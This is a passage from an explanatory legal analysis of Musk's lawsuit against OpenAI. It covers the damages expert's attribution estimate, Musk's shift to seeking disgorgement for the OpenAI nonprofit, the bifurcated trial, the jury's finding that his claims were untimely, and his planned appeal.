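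Gonzalez Rogers had been much blunter at the hearing on 13 March, where she called Wazzan's report weak and said a jury would understand that he was "pulling these numbers out of the air", according to The Information. Bloomberg Government quoted her as saying, "Do I find it convincing? Not really, not particularly persuasive." The claim on the nonprofit's stake would have been about $2.6 billion at the 2% figure she mentioned at the same hearing.

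Gonzalez Rogers could say all this and still admit the estimate because admissibility and weight are separate questions. A surveyor might value a house by comparing it with three nearby sales and ignoring a cheaper fourth. A jury can hear him, because the other side's lawyer can ask about the fourth sale and the jurors can decide whether it matters. He could not testify if he had no method that questioning could test. Gonzalez Rogers treated Wazzan like the surveyor who left out a sale. The Information reported that she let him testify on the grounds that he was essentially using startup maths.

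The judge's comments at the hearing are still hard to reconcile with her ruling. In their reply brief, the defendants quoted a 2020 decision, *NetFuel v. Cisco*, to argue that factors "plucked out of thin air" are not enough, and she then said nearly the same thing about Wazzan's numbers. If she meant it literally, she should have excluded them under Rule 702. More likely, she meant that his percentages were loose judgments and expected the jury to see that.

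The judge may also have considered the consequences of excluding Wazzan. She said at the hearing that without him, "this trial is done, because they have no evidence of damages, right?" PYMNTS reported that she was not prepared to throw out his testimony on the basis of "a five-page motion". She may have meant Microsoft's separate motion, since the joint one was much longer. She mentioned neither concern in her written order.

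Admitting the expert also carried less risk than it would have in an ordinary jury trial, because the judge would probably set the damages herself, and she already thought his numbers weak and was unlikely to be swayed by him. At the hearing she said that the jury's figure would probably be only advisory. By the time of the trial, according to Local News Matters, she had reserved the whole question of remedies for a second phase without the jury.

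### No competing figure from the defence

The defendants hired experts to rebut Wazzan, but neither the reply brief nor the judge's order mentions any of them proposing an attribution share. Musk's lawyers complained that these experts had offered no "quantitative method" for valuing his nonmonetary contributions. The defendants replied that "that is not their job", because Musk had to produce a reliable method.

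The defendants were correct about the burden, and they had a tactical reason to avoid naming a number. If their own expert had put Musk's share at even 2%, the court would have heard that a donor of $38 million might deserve $2.6 billion. But the choice was risky because, if Musk had won, Gonzalez Rogers would have had to settle on a percentage herself, and her own 2% had even less analysis behind it than Wazzan's 50% to 75%.

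## Who would receive the money, and how the trial ended

When Gonzalez Rogers admitted Wazzan's estimate on 25 March, Musk was seeking the money for himself. On 7 April he asked her to send all of it to the OpenAI nonprofit instead. This made the estimate much harder to use, because most of the gains Wazzan had calculated already belonged to the nonprofit.

### From Musk to the OpenAI charity

In his January notice, Musk said that he was "now entitled to disgorge" the gains. OpenAI read this as a demand for payment to Musk personally. So did Wazzan, who wrote in his report that Musk was entitled to recover the gains. When the defendants' lawyers asked Wazzan at his deposition whether the nonprofit would have to pay if Musk won, he answered that some of its "economic interests would transfer to Musk, yes".

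In 2025 Musk assembled a group of investors that tried to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97 billion, according to Local News Matters. In January 2026 he claimed up to $109.43 billion of the nonprofit's stake in the company. An award at the top of that range would have given him more than the group had offered for all the nonprofit's assets, though OpenAI had become more valuable in the meantime.

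In the amended notice of 7 April, Musk said he would not seek "a remedy directed to benefiting himself personally". All "ill-gotten gains", including Microsoft's, would go to the OpenAI charity, though he no longer gave an amount. He also asked for four other things:

- an injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit
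- the transfer to the charity of the two men's equity and other personal profits
- the unwinding of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, which he called the most fundamental of his requests

Musk gave up the money, but his rival company xAI could still have benefited from the other remedies. The lawyers who signed the amended notice also represented xAI in the lawsuit. Under the proposed injunction, the court would have kept authority over any OpenAI "product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction" that affected the founding commitments. The defendants said Musk's real motive was to help xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk's promise to take no money didn't answer that accusation, though a remedy that helps a competitor can still be the right one for a charity.

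### A payment from the nonprofit to itself

The nonprofit would have paid at least $65.5 billion to Musk under the January notice, but to itself under the amended one, so the amended payment would not have changed how much money it had.

At Wazzan's deposition, the defendants' lawyers asked what portion of the gains he had calculated for OpenAI was a gain by the nonprofit, and he said, "All of it." He had not calculated wrongful gains for Altman, Brockman, the vehicle that holds the employees' stake or any other OpenAI defendant.

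Only the Microsoft part of the estimate would have brought the nonprofit new money. That part was $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion, less than a fifth of the total at either end of the range.

Even the Microsoft figure no longer fitted the claim well. Wazzan had taken the part of Microsoft's gain that he thought should go back to the nonprofit and credited Musk with 50% to 75% of it. If the nonprofit was to receive the money, there was no obvious reason to reduce the amount to Musk's share. Wazzan's low figure implies a total gain of $101.5 billion. The nonprofit's 26.2% of that would be about $26.6 billion, twice the low figure. Musk could have kept the reduction by arguing that only the gains from his own donations were wrongful. But in the amended notice, he sought all the gains from the "unauthorized for-profit conversion and operations", a much broader category.

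The request for Altman's and Brockman's equity made more sense, because it would have moved money from individuals to the charity. Local News Matters put Brockman's wealth from OpenAI at around $30 billion, more than Wazzan's highest figure for Microsoft. If Musk had persuaded the court that the two men were not allowed to profit from the charity at all, an expert could have valued their equity without an attribution share. Musk had no such expert analysis.

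Unwinding the for-profit would also have undermined the damages estimate, which was based on the company's market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion because they expected a share of its future profits. If the court had turned the business back into a charity, the nonprofit might have controlled all of it, but there would have been no $500 billion valuation from which to calculate anyone's gains. Musk would have needed a new calculation that also accounted for the money Microsoft and others had invested.

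### OpenAI's objections

In its response of 10 April, OpenAI said Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and could not replace it just before the trial. It also disputed his right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf and said he lacked evidence.

The complaint about timing was strong. Evidence gathering had ended before January, and the trial was due to start on 27 April. At the pretrial conference in March, Musk's lawyer confirmed that Musk wanted the same remedy on every claim. The judge said, "So you're not seeking any other kind of remedy", and the lawyer did not disagree. Musk now wanted to unwind the October 2025 recapitalization, but his own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, had also argued for excluding documents about the attorneys general's review of the recapitalization,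 telling the judge that the review had "nothing to do with the issues in the case".

Musk argued that he was only specifying relief he had reserved in January. He had a reasonable case for the injunction, since the January notice mentioned one, but the sentence he relied on did not suggest that anyone other than Musk would receive the money. Another of his lawyers, Marc Toberoff, told the Wall Street Journal that returning assets to the charity had been "the essence of his complaint from the outset". This is hard to reconcile with the pretrial statement, in which Musk's lawyers said he needed disgorgement because of "the distinct harm he suffered".

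OpenAI's second objection was that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim. A derivative lawsuit is one that someone brings on behalf of an organization, with any money going to the organization. Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed three derivative claims because Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and OpenAI said he was now trying to revive them through the remedy he sought.

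Musk relied on a section of the California Corporations Code that lets a person with standing "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. He had the better argument about where the money should go. A donor who enforces a charitable trust is suing over the conditions of his own gift, and the natural remedy is to return the assets to the agreed use. The donor in the UCLA case was not trying to get its money back either. The amended remedy therefore suited Musk's main claim better than the one he had pursued until April, although it no longer matched Wazzan's calculation.

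OpenAI had a stronger argument against Musk's request to remove Altman from the board. Another section of the code allows only a director, enough of a charity's members or the attorney general to seek a director's removal, and Musk was none of these. California's attorney general had brought both cases Musk cited.

OpenAI also complained that Musk had no evidence for the new claim and had not identified the transactions, the assets or the amounts. Someone has to calculate the wrongful gains before a judge can order the return of "all" of them, although she can order someone's removal without an economist.

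Gonzalez Rogers abruptly closed a hearing on 13 April to the public without giving a reason. Afterwards she indicated that she might split the trial in two, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). She did so later that month, with liability first and remedies second, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported. By the week of closing arguments she had still not ruled on how far Musk could pursue the nonmonetary remedies, and Local News Matters wrote that nobody had yet explained how payment to the charity would work. Splitting the trial let her leave these questions until she knew whether Musk had won.

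### What remained of the claim at trial

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim of aiding and abetting against Microsoft. Nobody would now have to work out how much of Wazzan's total applied if Musk won on fraud alone.

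In January, Musk had reserved the right to seek punitive damages, but the amended notice did not include them among its five forms of relief. A plaintiff normally keeps punitive damages, so claiming them for himself would have broken Musk's promise to take nothing. Dropping the fraud claims also removed the most obvious basis for punitive damages.

Press reports continued to include a dollar figure for the claim, although Musk's latest filing did not. Bloomberg Government and Local News Matters used $134 billion, the top of Wazzan's January range, and changed only the recipient. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) said Musk wanted up to $150 billion for the nonprofit.

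The origin of the $150 billion is unclear. Someone might have updated Wazzan's formula with OpenAI's later valuation, which had risen to $852 billion by the time of the verdict, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. But using that valuation and leaving the nonprofit's stake at 26.2% gives $112 billion to $167 billion before adding anything for Microsoft. New investment may have reduced the nonprofit's percentage, which would lower those figures. The $134 billion comes from a court filing, although Musk wrote it when he wanted the money for himself.

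### Whether a judge or a jury decides disgorgement

The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal court for "legal" claims, which mostly seek money as compensation, but not for "equitable" claims, in which a judge orders someone to do something, such as return property or undo a transaction. Disgorgement is hard to classify because it usually requires someone to pay money, but judges developed much of it to stop trustees from profiting at the expense of the people they served.

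Before April, Musk's lawyers argued that his disgorgement claim was legal rather than equitable. They said the test was whether a plaintiff wanted a specific piece of property or "only a sum of money". On this view, a demand for the return of a stolen painting is equitable, while a demand for what the thief earned from selling it is legal. Musk wanted a sum of money for a benefit that the defendants had received "from him". In case the court found the claim equitable, his lawyers also argued that ordinary damages would be inadequate, which a plaintiff generally has to show to get an equitable remedy in federal court.

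The amended notice made the first argument very hard to maintain, because Musk now described all five of his requests, including the disgorgement, as "post-trial equitable relief from the Court" and no longer asked anyone to repay him for a benefit.

Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury of nine for the liability phase and could have rejected its findings. She reserved the decision on remedies for herself, so the jurors would not have chosen between 2% and 75%.

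### The remedies phase on 18 May

The lawyers gave their closing arguments on liability on Thursday 14 May. The jury was to start deliberating the following Monday, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers scheduled the remedies phase for the same morning, out of the jurors' view, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026). Local News Matters called this "an unusual twist". If the jury had taken several days and found for Musk, she would already have heard much of the evidence about money.

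Wazzan appears to have testified that morning. AIChief's *Musk Taps C. Paul Wazzan for Damage Assessment*, a one-paragraph summary of courtroom coverage by The Verge, names him in its headline and describes a witness struggling to answer the judge's questions. She asked how many investments Musk had made and how many had succeeded. The witness could not confirm the number, which the data company PitchBook puts at 11. He also could not give the usual failure rate for Silicon Valley startups or the average success rate of venture capital firms.

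Wazzan's attribution share assumed that Musk's money, advice and reputation had made OpenAI much more likely to succeed. One way to test this assumption would be to compare Musk's record with other investors'. If 8 of his 11 investments had succeeded when investors normally expect 2 or 3, his involvement might be worth a lot, although he might just be good at picking companies that would have done well without him. Wazzan had instead relied on Musk's stake in xAI.

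The questions also went beyond anything in the judge's March order. AIChief's account is second-hand and too short to show how the rest of the expert's testimony went, but it suggests he had not persuaded her by the time she would have had to set an amount.

### The verdict

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 that morning and finished at 10:23, according to Tom's Hardware. They had heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. They found unanimously that Musk had brought both of his claims against OpenAI too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding as her own. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quoted her as saying, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict".

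Musk sued in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew or should have known of the wrong before August 2022 under the two-year limit, or before August 2021 under the three-year limit. The jury rejected his argument that he had no reason to sue until 2023.

The time limit was a particular problem for a claim this large. Wazzan had counted all the gains since the for-profit began in 2019, so his total depended on a wrong that happened early. If Musk had sued only over something recent, such as the 2025 recapitalization, he would have been in time, but he could not have claimed the growth in OpenAI's value before then. To recover the full amount, he had to show that he discovered the early wrong late enough to still sue over it, and the 2018 term sheet made that difficult.

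The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman violated it, questions that Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) had described as central to the case. The remedies phase stopped partway through, so Gonzalez Rogers never chose an attribution share or decided whether the nonprofit could both pay and receive the money.

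### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. Molo called the decision "technical" and said the grounds for an appeal were strong.

Gonzalez Rogers had brought only a few of Musk's claims to trial early, leaving his other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later. A party normally can't appeal until the whole case ends. Molo told reporters that he expected to ask her permission to appeal sooner, which federal rules let her grant if she finds no good reason for delay.

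Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought an appeal on this kind of finding would be "very rare" because the deadline is "usually a clear rule". Musk can challenge how Judge Gonzalez Rogers explained the law, and the Ninth Circuit would consider that afresh. But what he knew and when are questions of fact, on which an appeals court defers heavily to the trial court. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

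If Musk won the appeal, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust before Gonzalez Rogers returned to his request for money and Wazzan's unfinished testimony.
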